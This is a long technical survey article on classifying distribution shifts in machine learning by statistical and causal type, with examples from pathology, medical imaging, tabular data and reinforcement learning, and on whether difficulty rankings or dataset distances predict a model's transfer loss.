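# Classifying distribution shifts by physical cause, and whether ranking their difficulty predicts where learned models fail

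## What a distribution shift is and what it means to rank one as harder than another

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the distribution of the data it is used on. The standard guarantees for a model's accuracy assume that the two distributions are the same. They often differ, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner, somebody knocks a camera out of place, or a storm is stronger than any on record. Only some of these changes ruin a model, and engineers would like to know beforehand which ones will, so they rank shifts by expected difficulty. Only measurement can show whether such a ranking matches the losses of a real model, and whether a ranking found on one model holds for another.

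### A tumour classifier in five hospitals

To find out whether breast cancer has spread, a pathologist examines a thin slice of lymph node stained with the dyes hematoxylin and eosin. A slide scanner, in effect a motorised microscope with a camera, turns the slide into a digital image. In *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) released such images from five Dutch medical centres. The staining differed between centres, and the images came from three makes of scanner.

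Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) cut 50 of these slides into about 450,000 small patches for *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for testing models under real shifts. They trained a neural network on patches from three hospitals to tell whether the centre of a patch contains tumour, then tested it on patches from the other two. The three training hospitals are the source, and each new hospital is a target. Guessing gets 50% on this task. Averaged over ten training runs, the network's accuracy was 93.2% on the source, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

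The transfer loss is how much worse the model does on the target. With P for the source distribution, Q for the target, f for the model and ℓ for the error on one example, it is

transfer loss = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where E stands for the average. Here that comes to 8.3 percentage points at the fourth hospital and 22.9 at the fifth. Whether either counts as a transfer failure depends on the use: a tool that sorts slides for a pathologist to check can tolerate more than one that issues diagnoses. The average can also conceal a group of patients who fare much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that searches for such groups, once a domain expert has fixed the smallest group and the smallest loss worth reporting.

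Accuracy can drop without the shift being the cause, since the fifth hospital's slides might be harder to read. To check this, Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so most of the accuracy gap from the source data came from the model's unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides.

Not every shift reduces accuracy. Koh and colleagues list five datasets with real shifts and no appreciable drop, including object recognition for driving across locations and the sentiment of product reviews across categories and years. *Aligning Cellular Sheaves with Classifier Attention for Interpretable Weakly-Supervised Pathology Localization* (2026) reports a model that located tumour equally well on the five-hospital slides and on an earlier release from the same project. The paper describes the hospitals as new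 to the model, but Litjens and colleagues list two of the five hospitals in both releases, which makes the result less surprising.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The usual classification goes by which part of the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y changes. That distribution factors in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y), and Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, sets out the three standard types as changes to a single factor:

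- Covariate shift: P(X) P(Y|X) becomes Q(X) P(Y|X). A scanner gets a brighter lamp. The images come out paler, and a pathologist would still give any particular image the same label.
- Label shift: P(Y) P(X|Y) becomes Q(Y) P(X|Y). A screening campaign brings in more healthy patients. Tumour turns up in fewer slides and looks as it always did.
- Concept shift: P(X) P(Y|X) becomes P(X) Q(Y|X). A thermometer drifts by two degrees, and a reading of 20 now goes with a true temperature of 22.

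In the hospital case, Koh and colleagues removed label shift by giving every split equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. All five hospitals also share one definition of tumour, so most of what remains is covariate shift. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, used that shared definition to separate covariate shift from changes in what a label means. Koyun tested eight pathology models on all 20 transfers from one hospital to another, and on four transfers between datasets where the meaning of a positive label changes along with the tissue and the site. More labelled source data improved the models' probability estimates across the hospitals and often worsened them where the label definition changed. Whether the extra data helped or hurt correlated with how well the model transferred in the first place, even within a single dataset, so the type of shift was not the whole explanation.

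These types describe the data and leave the cause open. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trace changes in P(X) to data from another time or place and to groups missing from the training set, and changes in P(Y|X) to measurement error, altered behaviour and unrecorded variables. Real shifts usually mix the two. The type even depends on what somebody wrote down. Suppose a model predicts income from a person's age and schooling, and the local wage level Z is not in the table. Then

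P(Y|X) = Σ_z P(Y|X, Z=z) P(Z=z|X),

and a move to a richer state changes P(Z|X), hence P(Y|X), although people with the same age, schooling and local wages earn what they did before. With Z in the table the same move would be a covariate shift. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, who studied 7,650 moves between US states, give missing variables as the reason concept shift is so common in tables, while covariate shift prevails in images. Classifications by cause name the scanner or the labelling rule itself.

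The statistical types do not give an order of difficulty either. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) suggests that concept shift is perhaps the hardest to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is exactly what a supervised model estimates. This is weak as a general ranking, because the drifting thermometer is a concept shift that a single subtraction corrects, while the model lost 23 points at the fifth hospital even though the labelling rule had not changed.

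### What a ranking rests on

A ranking in advance orders shifts before anyone knows the model's error on the targets, while a measured ranking orders them by a particular model's transfer loss. People rank shifts in advance on three kinds of grounds.

Rankings of difficulty are most often based on physical reasoning or expert judgement. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital as their test because its patches looked the most distinctive. This was in effect a ranking by eye, and their network's accuracy was consistent with it.

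Another basis for ranking is a measured distance between the datasets, such as the proxy A-distance, which is larger when the two are easier to tell apart. Such a measure does little to show which hospitals will be harder if nearly every hospital is easy to recognise. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) examined 20 foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on many slides for reuse in other tasks. For every model, a simple classifier could identify the hospital of origin from the internal representation, with a balanced accuracy between 0.91 and 1.00.

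The remaining basis for ranking difficulty is experience with other models. Other models did worse on the fifth hospital in a benchmark, so the next model will presumably struggle there too. Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, trained the same architecture again and got the same order. Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, trained three different architectures on the same three hospitals, and two of the three gave the reverse order.

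| Network | Source accuracy | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% | Koh and colleagues |
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 96.6% | 78.7% | 67.3% | Vadlamani and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 91.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% | Siddique and colleagues |
| Small vision transformer | 89.2% | 76.1% | 67.3% | Siddique and colleagues |
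| Evidence Field (10,550 parameters) | 93.4% | 84.5% | 86.8% | Siddique and colleagues |

The reversal is only suggestive. The two target hospitals contribute eight and nine patients, and the ResNet's 95% intervals for separating tumour from normal tissue overlap almost entirely. Accuracy also depends on chance in training. In the runs by Koh and colleagues, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points across copies of one network that differed only in their random starting point. A ranking measured from a single run of one model is therefore weak evidence of the ranking for another model.

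### What a ranking claims

A ranking can assert quite different things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The most modest claim ranks shifts along one axis, such as saying that moving the camera by 20 cm is harder for a model than moving it by 5 cm. Only one physical quantity varies, so the comparison has a clear meaning. The ranking can still be wrong, for instance when the training set includes pictures from the 20 cm position, or when the model is already guessing at 5 cm, so moving the camera farther doesn't lower its accuracy.

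Ranking different causes against each other requires a stronger claim, such as that moving the camera is worse than changing the light. *PLISM*, a pathology dataset, can be used to test such a claim because it shows the same tissues under 13 staining protocols and seven scanners, in all 91 combinations. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) measured how often seven foundation models could match an image tile to the same spot in the tissue, among 256 candidates, after a change of scanner or stain. The models succeeded 75% to 98% of the time across scanners and 56% to 83% across stains, and every model did worse across stains. However, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* that such models still suffer from scanner bias.

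Agreement among seven models is good evidence about this dataset, but the stain comparison includes a change that the scanner comparison does not. Two scanners photograph the same slice of tissue, while two stains need neighbouring slices, which do not contain exactly the same cells.

Another problem, about as serious, is that different kinds of shift share no unit. Nobody can say that moving a camera 10 cm and doubling the brightness are equally large changes. Suppose a model loses 0.8 percentage points for every centimetre the camera moves and 6 points when the brightness doubles. A tester who moves the camera 5 cm finds a loss of 4 points and reports that the brightness shift is harder. Another tester who moves it 10 cm finds a loss of 8 points and reports that the camera shift is harder. Both measured correctly, but their rankings depend on the magnitudes they chose.

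One partial remedy is to vary each factor over the range the model will meet in a given workplace. The resulting ranking is useful there but may be wrong elsewhere. Another remedy is to divide each change by that factor's spread in the training data, but this fails when the spread is zero, as it is for camera position if the camera never moved during data collection. The safest course is to publish the loss at several magnitudes of each factor, so that readers can see where the curves cross and the ranking changes.

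The most demanding claim states the size of the loss. The hospitals are in the same order in both DenseNet rows of the table, but the loss at the fourth hospital is 8.3 points in one row and 17.9 in the other. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs to know the size of the loss, which can't be read from the order.

### Comparing two rankings

The Spearman correlation measures how well two orderings agree. For n items without ties, with d the difference between an item's two ranks,

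ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Take four invented shifts for a tumour classifier. An expert ranks them in advance, with 1 the hardest, and two models then show these losses:

| Shift | Expert's rank | Model A: loss (rank) | Model B: loss (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stain | 1 | 14 points (1) | 3 points (4) |
| New scanner | 2 | 5 points (3) | 12 points (1) |
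| Thicker tissue slices | 3 | 9 points (2) | 7 points (2) |
| Older patients | 4 | 1 point (4) | 4 points (3) |

For model A, the rank differences are 0, −1, 1 and 0. Their squares sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For model B, the squares sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. The expert predicted the difficulty ranking well for A but slightly worse than chance for B. Between the two models ρ is −0.4, so the results on A would have predicted those on B poorly.

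A high ρ is weak evidence when only a few shifts are ranked. Four shifts can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders have a ρ of 0.8 or more with any fixed ranking, so a random guess does that well one time in six. With more items, though, chance becomes a less plausible explanation. Grisi and colleagues ranked their 20 models by robustness on three benchmarks and found correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, which are very unlikely to be due to luck. The coefficient also ignores the size of the losses. Swapping two neighbouring shifts lowers it by the same amount whether their losses differ by a tenth of a point or by ten points.

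### Training coverage

The difficulty of a shift depends largely on the model's training data. Training coverage is the region of inputs, or of the model's internal representation, that the training data fill. The model interpolates between known examples inside this region and extrapolates outside it. A model trained on steel slabs 2 to 10 mm thick interpolates at 6.5 mm and extrapolates at 14 mm. The boundary is less obvious with several variables. If all the thick slabs in the training set were cold, a thick, hot slab lies outside the coverage, even though its thickness and temperature are each within range.

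Cai and colleagues build this idea into the transfer loss. Let R_P(x) be the model's expected error at input x under the source relation between X and Y, and R_Q(x) the same under the target relation. Let S be a distribution concentrated on inputs common to both, with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x)), where p and q are the source and target densities. Then

transfer loss = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

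The first bracket grows when the target has more of the cases that were already hard in the source. The middle term measures concept shift, using only the kinds of examples found in both datasets. The last bracket grows when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. In one example, a model that predicts employment falls from 70% accuracy in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. Reweighting the West Virginia data may help if the first bracket accounts for most of the drop. New labels or additional variables may be needed if the middle term is large, and a survey of the groups missing from the West Virginia data may be needed if the last bracket is large.

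Coverage also explains why a ranking applies only to a particular model and training set. Koh and colleagues recovered about 12 points by moving a single slide from the fifth hospital into training, even though the hospital's stain and scanner stayed the same.

Even the distinction between covariate and concept shift breaks down outside the source data's coverage, because without source examples near an input there is no source value of P(Y|X) to compare with the target's. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) and its follow-up, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), address this with optimal transport, which maps one distribution onto another with the least total movement. They pair source inputs with target inputs and compare the labels within each pair. The resulting number is well defined but depends on which inputs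 count as close. We need knowledge of the steel, not just the data, to tell whether a 14 mm slab obeys the same law as a 10 mm one.

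## Classifying shifts by what changed in the world

A medical image and its label result from a chain of events. A patient has a disease, the disease alters the anatomy, a scanner records the anatomy, and somebody writes down a diagnosis. In the causal view, each step is a mechanism, and a distribution shift means that one or more mechanisms work differently in the target domain than in the source domain. Classifying the shift means identifying which mechanisms changed. An engineer who knows that the scanner changed knows what to recalibrate and can sometimes predict which of the model's learned relations will still hold.

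### Mechanisms and the direction of prediction

Let V₁, …, Vₙ be the variables and pa(Vᵢ) the direct causes of Vᵢ. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor for each mechanism:

P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Vᵢ | pa(Vᵢ)).

Probability theory allows other factorisations of the same distribution, but their factors need not match anything that can change on its own. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example in which a child lets a ball roll from a starting position X and a light barrier measures its speed Y. Replacing the child with an older one, who tends to pick higher positions, changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Moving the light barrier changes only P(Y|X). Changing P(Y) while keeping P(X|Y) fixed would require replacing the child and adjusting the light barrier so that the two changes match, which hardly ever happens by accident.

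In a causal task, a model predicts an effect from its cause, and in an anticausal task it predicts a cause from its effect. To tell which kind a task is, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest imagining that somebody edits the image before anyone labels it. If the edit could change the label, the image causes the label. Radiologists who outline a brain tumour on a scan follow the pixels, so predicting their outlines is a causal task. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the result of a biopsy, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. Some cases are unclear, such as predicting a radiology report, which may draw on blood tests as well as the scan.

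The causal direction affects how useful unlabelled target data can be. In a causal task, P(X) carries no information about P(Y|X), so unlabelled scans from a new hospital cannot, in theory, show how its radiologists draw outlines. Castro and colleagues grant that the scans may still help stabilise an imperfect model. In an anticausal task, the images may cluster by disease, in which case unlabelled images can help place the boundary between clusters.

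### Five types of shift in medical imaging

Castro and colleagues add a variable Z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image X is an imperfect measurement of it. A causal task runs from anatomy to image to label,

P(X, Y, Z) = P(Z) P(X|Z) P(Y|X),

and an anticausal task runs from disease to anatomy to image,

P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) P(Z|Y) P(X|Z).

The two lines contain five different factors, and each factor gives a type of shift.

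| Type | Factor that changes | Task | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | P(Z) | Causal | The training patients were mostly old, and the new ones are younger | None needed if the training data cover the new patients |
| Annotation | P(Y\|X) | Causal | Senior radiologists drew the outlines at one centre and trainees at another | Relabel some of the data |
| Prevalence | P(Y) | Anticausal | The disease is rarer in the new region | Reweight by the new frequency |
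| Manifestation | P(Z\|Y) | Anticausal | The same disease changes the anatomy in another way | None without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | P(X\|Z) | Either | A research scanner gives way to a clinical one with a weaker magnet | Normalise the images, or use domain adaptation |

Including Z separates changes that look the same in the data. Younger patients and a new scanner both change P(X), but only the patients change P(Z). Whether a new scanner causes a pure covariate shift depends on the direction of the task, that is, whether the label is derived from the image. Radiologists draw their outlines from the image, so P(Y|X) can stay the same when the scanner changes. But biopsy results don't come from the image, so if the new scanner blurs small tumours, a clean-looking image becomes weaker evidence of health and P(Y|X) changes too.

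Castro and colleagues call population shift directly transportable, meaning that the same predictor is valid in both populations. But they give no guarantee for kinds of patients missing from the training data, and a population shift can introduce such patients even though this type of shift is harmless in principle.

Datasets also differ because people choose what goes into them. Excluding noisy scans has much the same effect as an acquisition shift, and recruiting patients by diagnosis has the effect of a prevalence shift. When inclusion depends on both the image and the diagnosis, the dataset contains associations that don't exist in the wider population, and removing them requires knowing how the selection worked.

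### A rarer disease and a worse scanner

A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence, it flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so a positive result is right 50% of the time. If prevalence falls to 1% but the images of sick and healthy patients look exactly as they did before, the test flags 9 of 10 sick patients and 99 of 990 healthy ones, so a positive result is right 9 times in 108, or 8.3% of the time.

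Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the probabilities without a single new label:

new odds = old odds × [Q(Y=1)/P(Y=1)] / [Q(Y=0)/P(Y=0)].

Here the old odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying them by (0.01/0.10)/(0.99/0.90) = 0.091 again gives a probability of 8.3%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer in the gullet, lists the steps of deployment where this matters most: recalibrating the model, turning its scores into decisions, and assessing its performance.

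Suppose instead that prevalence stays at 10% and a worse scanner lowers sensitivity to 70%. The test now misses 30 of the 100 sick patients, up from 10. Correcting for prevalence doesn't help detect the additional 20. A lower threshold might catch some of them, but it would also cause more false alarms.

Which of these shifts is harder depends on the measure of loss, even when the model, the patients and the sizes of both shifts are fixed. Accuracy stays at 90% when the disease becomes rarer and falls to 88% with the worse scanner, so the scanner is the harder shift by that measure. But the rarer disease does far more damage to the share of positive results that are correct, which drops from 50% to 8.3%, compared with 44% for the worse scanner.

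### How many mechanisms change at once

Many methods rely on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that real changes affect few mechanisms. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) uses it to work out which variables cause which. In the test example above, only P(Y) changed in the causal factorisation when the disease became rarer. With the test result as X, the factorisation P(X) P(Y|X), which runs against the causal direction, changed in both parts. The share of positive results fell from 18% to 10.8%, and the probability of disease given a positive result changed too. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) concludes that a causal model needs adapting only in the parts that changed, while a model with a non-causal factorisation may need retraining as a whole.

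The hypothesis has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests, because researchers tend to assume it instead of testing it. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds it into a statistical prior that favours small probabilities of change. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that each mechanism differs between any two contexts with a probability below one half. That is a lenient definition of "few", since with ten mechanisms and a probability of 0.4 each, four would change on average.

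Medical datasets do not obviously satisfy even the lenient version. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists changes of scanner, prevalence and population together when comparing two large chest X-ray collections, and again when comparing eye-image collections. A single obvious difference can also have several effects. *From Adults to Children* (2026), which studies chest X-ray models, notes that characteristics such as age can change both how the images look and how often each finding occurs.

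Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what people compare and which variables they record. Replacing one scanner in one hospital may well change a single mechanism, while moving to a hospital in another country changes many. One change can also look like several if an unrecorded common cause, such as smoking, shifts every variable it affects. The hypothesis could therefore be true of the world but fail in a dataset that omits such causes.

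### One pattern in the data, several causes

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model performs well at the hospital that built it but badly at another. Because the inputs are distributed differently there, the investigators reweight the training data to resemble the new patients, which is the standard correction for covariate shift, but this barely helps. They then find that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the remedy is to calibrate the instruments.

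A new mechanism, an unrecorded variable and a biased selection of patients can all change P(Y|X), so investigators cannot identify the cause from the statistics alone. Butler and colleagues therefore sort the sources of change by where they arise. The patients may differ, as when a model built on hospital admissions is used in general practice, where people come at an earlier stage of disease. The recording may differ, as when patients report their own weight instead of being weighed. The definition of a disease may also differ. Doctors used to define sepsis by signs of inflammation and now define it by signs of organ failure. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code in the international classification until April 2020, so earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or respiratory distress. These groups overlap, and Butler and colleagues think that in healthcare several parts of the distribution change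 at once more often than not.

A causal graph can help before any target data exist. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, consider a model that screens for meningitis using blood pressure and prescriptions of beta blockers, drugs that lower blood pressure. Smoking raises the risk of meningitis and also causes heart disease, for which doctors prescribe beta blockers. If the data do not include smoking, a prescription becomes a clue to smoking and so to meningitis, but the strength of the clue depends on local prescribing habits. The effects of meningitis and beta blockers on blood pressure are physiological, so they should be the same everywhere.

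Dropping the prescription from the model is not enough, because blood pressure still depends on it. Subbaswamy and Saria instead estimate what the blood pressure would have been without the drug and give the model that value, which keeps the stable relation and removes the unstable one. Their method requires a correct graph and assumes that the drug's effect adds to the others. It in effect predicts which relations will break, but not how large the loss will be, and Butler and colleagues point to benchmark results in which unstable relations remained useful.

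### Identifying the type from unlabelled images

If the remedy depends on the type of shift, a hospital needs to identify the type, usually before it has new labels. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure that sorts shifts into prevalence shift, covariate shift or a mixture.

The procedure compares new images with a reference set, using both the diagnostic model's outputs and the features that another network, trained without labels, extracts from the images. If either differs, the procedure estimates the new disease prevalence, resamples the reference set to match it, and repeats the comparison. If the features no longer differ, only prevalence changed. If they still differ, the images themselves changed, and a further check of the outputs indicates whether prevalence changed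 too.

Detecting these shifts requires comparing both outputs and features. On mammograms from 250 examinations, tests on outputs alone detected only 25% of scanner changes, while most tests on features detected at least 80%. Tests on outputs also detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. But tests on features missed more than half of the prevalence shifts.

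| Shift | Test images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Acquisition | 500 (250 examinations for mammograms) | 89% |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 85% |

These figures are averages across datasets and strengths of shift. Mixtures of acquisition and prevalence shift were identified every time in the eye images but only 77% of the time in one chest X-ray collection. Roschewitz and colleagues created the shifts by resampling existing datasets, so the correct answer was always one of the available types.

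If the procedure identifies a covariate shift, it still cannot distinguish a change in the patients from a change in the scanner without further information, such as the patients' ages. No method of this kind can detect a pure annotation shift, because only the labels change and the procedure has no access to them. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for prevalence can badly distort a model's probabilities when the real cause is a change in the images.

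### Shifts for a system that acts

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. Its data come from a loop, and its own behaviour influences what it sees next. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, factor one step of the loop into state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r:

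p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s,o) p(s′|s,a) p(r|s,a,s′).

A shift changes at least one of five components: the distribution of starting states, how the agent observes the state, how its software or hardware carries out its policy (the rule for choosing actions), the dynamics of the environment, or the rule for rewards. The taxonomy separately records whether the change happens between training and use, during continuing interaction, or both. The observed effects of a shift, such as unfamiliar states or lower rewards, do not identify which component changed.

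Under this classification, an agent that reaches new states because it has learned something has not undergone a shift. Obstacles that always move by the same rule don't count as a shift either, even though the scene differs at every step, but replacing that rule with random movement does.

The causes of a shift can be hidden here too. Suppose an agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but its camera image is mirrored, so it still sees "left" in 70% of its starts. Both the starting positions and the camera have changed, but the distribution of initial observations is the same. The change can therefore go unnoticed until the agent moves and the image moves the wrong way.

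Wibowo and colleagues also compared performance losses by component, using published results for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a controller trained by PPO, a widely used algorithm. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the observations cut the robot's score by 84%, while adding the same amount to the actions cut it by 34%. As with the camera and the brightness, the comparison depends on the magnitudes chosen.

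In their own experiment, they changed each component in turn in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal. Three learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, trained for 250 episodes before the change and 150 after it, in five runs each. DQN recovered best when the obstacles began to move, but for PPO that change did the most harm. A shifted field of view caused sharp drops for DQN and A2C but only a small decline for PPO. The experiment used one toy environment and one version of each change, and it measured recovery during learning as well as the immediate loss. Still, it is direct evidence that a difficulty ranking of the components need not hold across learners, even with the same environment and changes.

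### Does difficulty follow the causal type?

In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) argue that changes in the predictive mechanism P(Y|X) are harder to handle than changes in marginal distributions such as P(X) and P(Y). They call a change in P(Y|X) concept shift and consider it the most severe form. They reason that existing methods can partly correct covariate, label and conditional shift (a change in P(X|Y)) because something in the data stays stable, but when P(Y|X) changes, the relation the model learned is wrong.

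This is a reasonable argument about how hard a shift is to correct without new labels. A model cannot learn a new diagnostic rule from unlabelled images alone, and Castro and colleagues also see no clear solution for annotation shift except relabelling. But they put manifestation shift in the same position, while Abdelsamea and colleagues consider the corresponding conditional shift partly correctable.

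Knowing the cause can overturn even this order, as in the drifting thermometer example. Technicians could likewise calibrate the monitors in the sepsis example without knowing any patient's diagnosis. Butler and colleagues mention another case from recordings of brain activity, where a drifting reference voltage adds a similar error to neighbouring channels. Subtracting the channels' average removes most of this error.

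A concept shift can be impossible to correct without labels and still reduce accuracy only slightly. Suppose the images stay the same and a new guideline changes the label of 3% of them. The model gives the same answers as before, so its accuracy can fall by at most 3 percentage points. A change in P(X) has no such limit, as the fifth hospital's slides showed.

Few medical imaging studies measure how much performance is lost to each type of shift. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) give the most direct measurements in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*. They trained networks to outline multiple sclerosis lesions in the brain, using data from 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators, and divided the drop in performance between changes in image acquisition and changes in annotation.

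Dividing the loss needs care because the combined effect of two changes may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that new annotation alone lowers a model's score by 4 points, a new scanner alone lowers it by 6, and both together lower it by 14. Annotation then accounts for 4 points of the loss if it changes first and 8 if it changes second. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over the possible orders, which assigns 6 points to annotation and 8 to the scanner. Nobody has data for every combination of old and new mechanisms, so Gordaliza and colleagues estimated the missing ones by reweighting the source data. The table gives the mean and spread of the loss in Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap.

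| What changed | Loss due to annotation | Loss due to acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| The imaging centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

The order of severity reverses between experiments, partly because each was designed to vary one mechanism. Comparing the two large entries is more informative. A change of annotator, which is a concept shift, lowered performance about as much as a change of scanner. If severity depended on causal type, the annotator change should have had a clearly different effect. However, the spreads are wider than the means, and Gordaliza and colleagues have not yet checked their attributions on synthetic data with a known answer. The result does not support the proposed order, but a sample of 53 patients is too small to refute it.

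Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) report much larger losses in *RadEdit*. They used a generative model to edit one feature of a chest X-ray while leaving the rest largely unchanged. For each kind of shift, they tested a model with a known weakness and a second model with better training data.

| Simulated shift | Task and measure | Weak model | More robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Detecting COVID-19, accuracy | 99.1% → 5.5% | 74.4% → 76.0% |
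| Manifestation | Detecting a collapsed lung, accuracy | 93.3% → 17.9% | 93.7% → 81.7% |
| Population | Outlining the lungs, Dice score | Falls by 3.6 to 12.4 points | Falls by 1.6 to 8.2 points |

The weak COVID-19 detector was trained on positive images from one collection and negative images from another, and it learned to tell the collections apart. It still classified images as positive after editing had removed the signs of disease but kept the marks of the source. Similarly, the weak model for collapsed lungs had learned to detect the tube that doctors insert as treatment. Only 16 real test images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and Pérez-García and colleagues produced 628 more.

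These figures do not show that acquisition shift is harder than manifestation or population shift, because the tasks and measures differ. The edited test sets for the two detection tasks also contain only negative cases, the worst possible mix for a model that answers "positive" too readily. The acquisition case is also hard to classify. Its cause is a difference between hospitals, but P(Y|X) changed too, because marks that had always accompanied disease no longer did. A defender of the proposed order could therefore count this near-total failure as a concept shift.

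In the same simulated acquisition shift, one detector lost 94 points and the other lost nothing, so the type of shift alone could not have predicted the loss. Within the population shift, adding a pacemaker to the image reduced both models' Dice scores the most, followed by adding consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter) and then pulmonary edema (a build-up of fluid). The models agreed on this order, but three items are too few for that to be strong evidence.

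## Why the distance between two datasets does not settle the loss, and how adaptation fails

The two COVID-19 detectors showed that the causal type of a shift is not enough to predict a model's loss. An alternative is to measure the distance between the source and target data, which requires no target labels and gives a number for ranking shifts. A theorem relates such a distance to the error on the target, but it is too weak to justify a ranking.

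### The bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the theorem for classifiers that answer yes or no. Let H be the set of classifiers a learner can choose from, for example all linear ones, and write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error rates of a classifier h on the source and the target. Then every h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

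The first term is the error on the source, which ordinary testing measures.

The second term contains the HΔH-divergence, a distance built from disagreements between classifiers. Take two classifiers h and h′ from H, and count how often they disagree on source inputs and how often on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair can produce:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 sup |P_S(h(X) ≠ h′(X)) − P_T(h(X) ≠ h′(X))|, over all h, h′ in H.

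If two classifiers in the model class disagree on 5% of the source inputs and 45% of the target inputs, the divergence is at least 0.8. Calculating it doesn't require any labels.

The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), that any single classifier h* in H can reach on the two domains. If λ is large, no classifier in H works well on both datasets.

The proof starts from the fact that the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. Moving from the target to the source changes this rate of disagreement by at most half the divergence. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). The target error of h is therefore at most ε_S(h) plus half the divergence plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*. With a source error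 of 5%, a divergence of 0.4 and a λ of 3%, the target error is at most 28%.

Earlier bounds used the total variation distance, which compares the probabilities of every possible set of inputs. Nobody can estimate that distance reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that could not affect any classifier in H. The HΔH-divergence avoids both problems if H is not too complex. However, the full theorem adds a term for the error in estimating it, which depends on the number of unlabelled examples. For linear classifiers on nine measurements, with 100,000 examples from each distribution and 95% confidence, that term alone is about 20 percentage points.

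### Why an upper bound gives no ranking

Suppose the bound allows a target error of up to 28% for one shift and up to 50% for another. The true errors could still be 25% for the first and 6% for the second, because the order of the upper limits does not determine the order of the errors. To prove from bounds that one shift is harder than another, one would also need a lower bound on its error that exceeds the other's upper bound.

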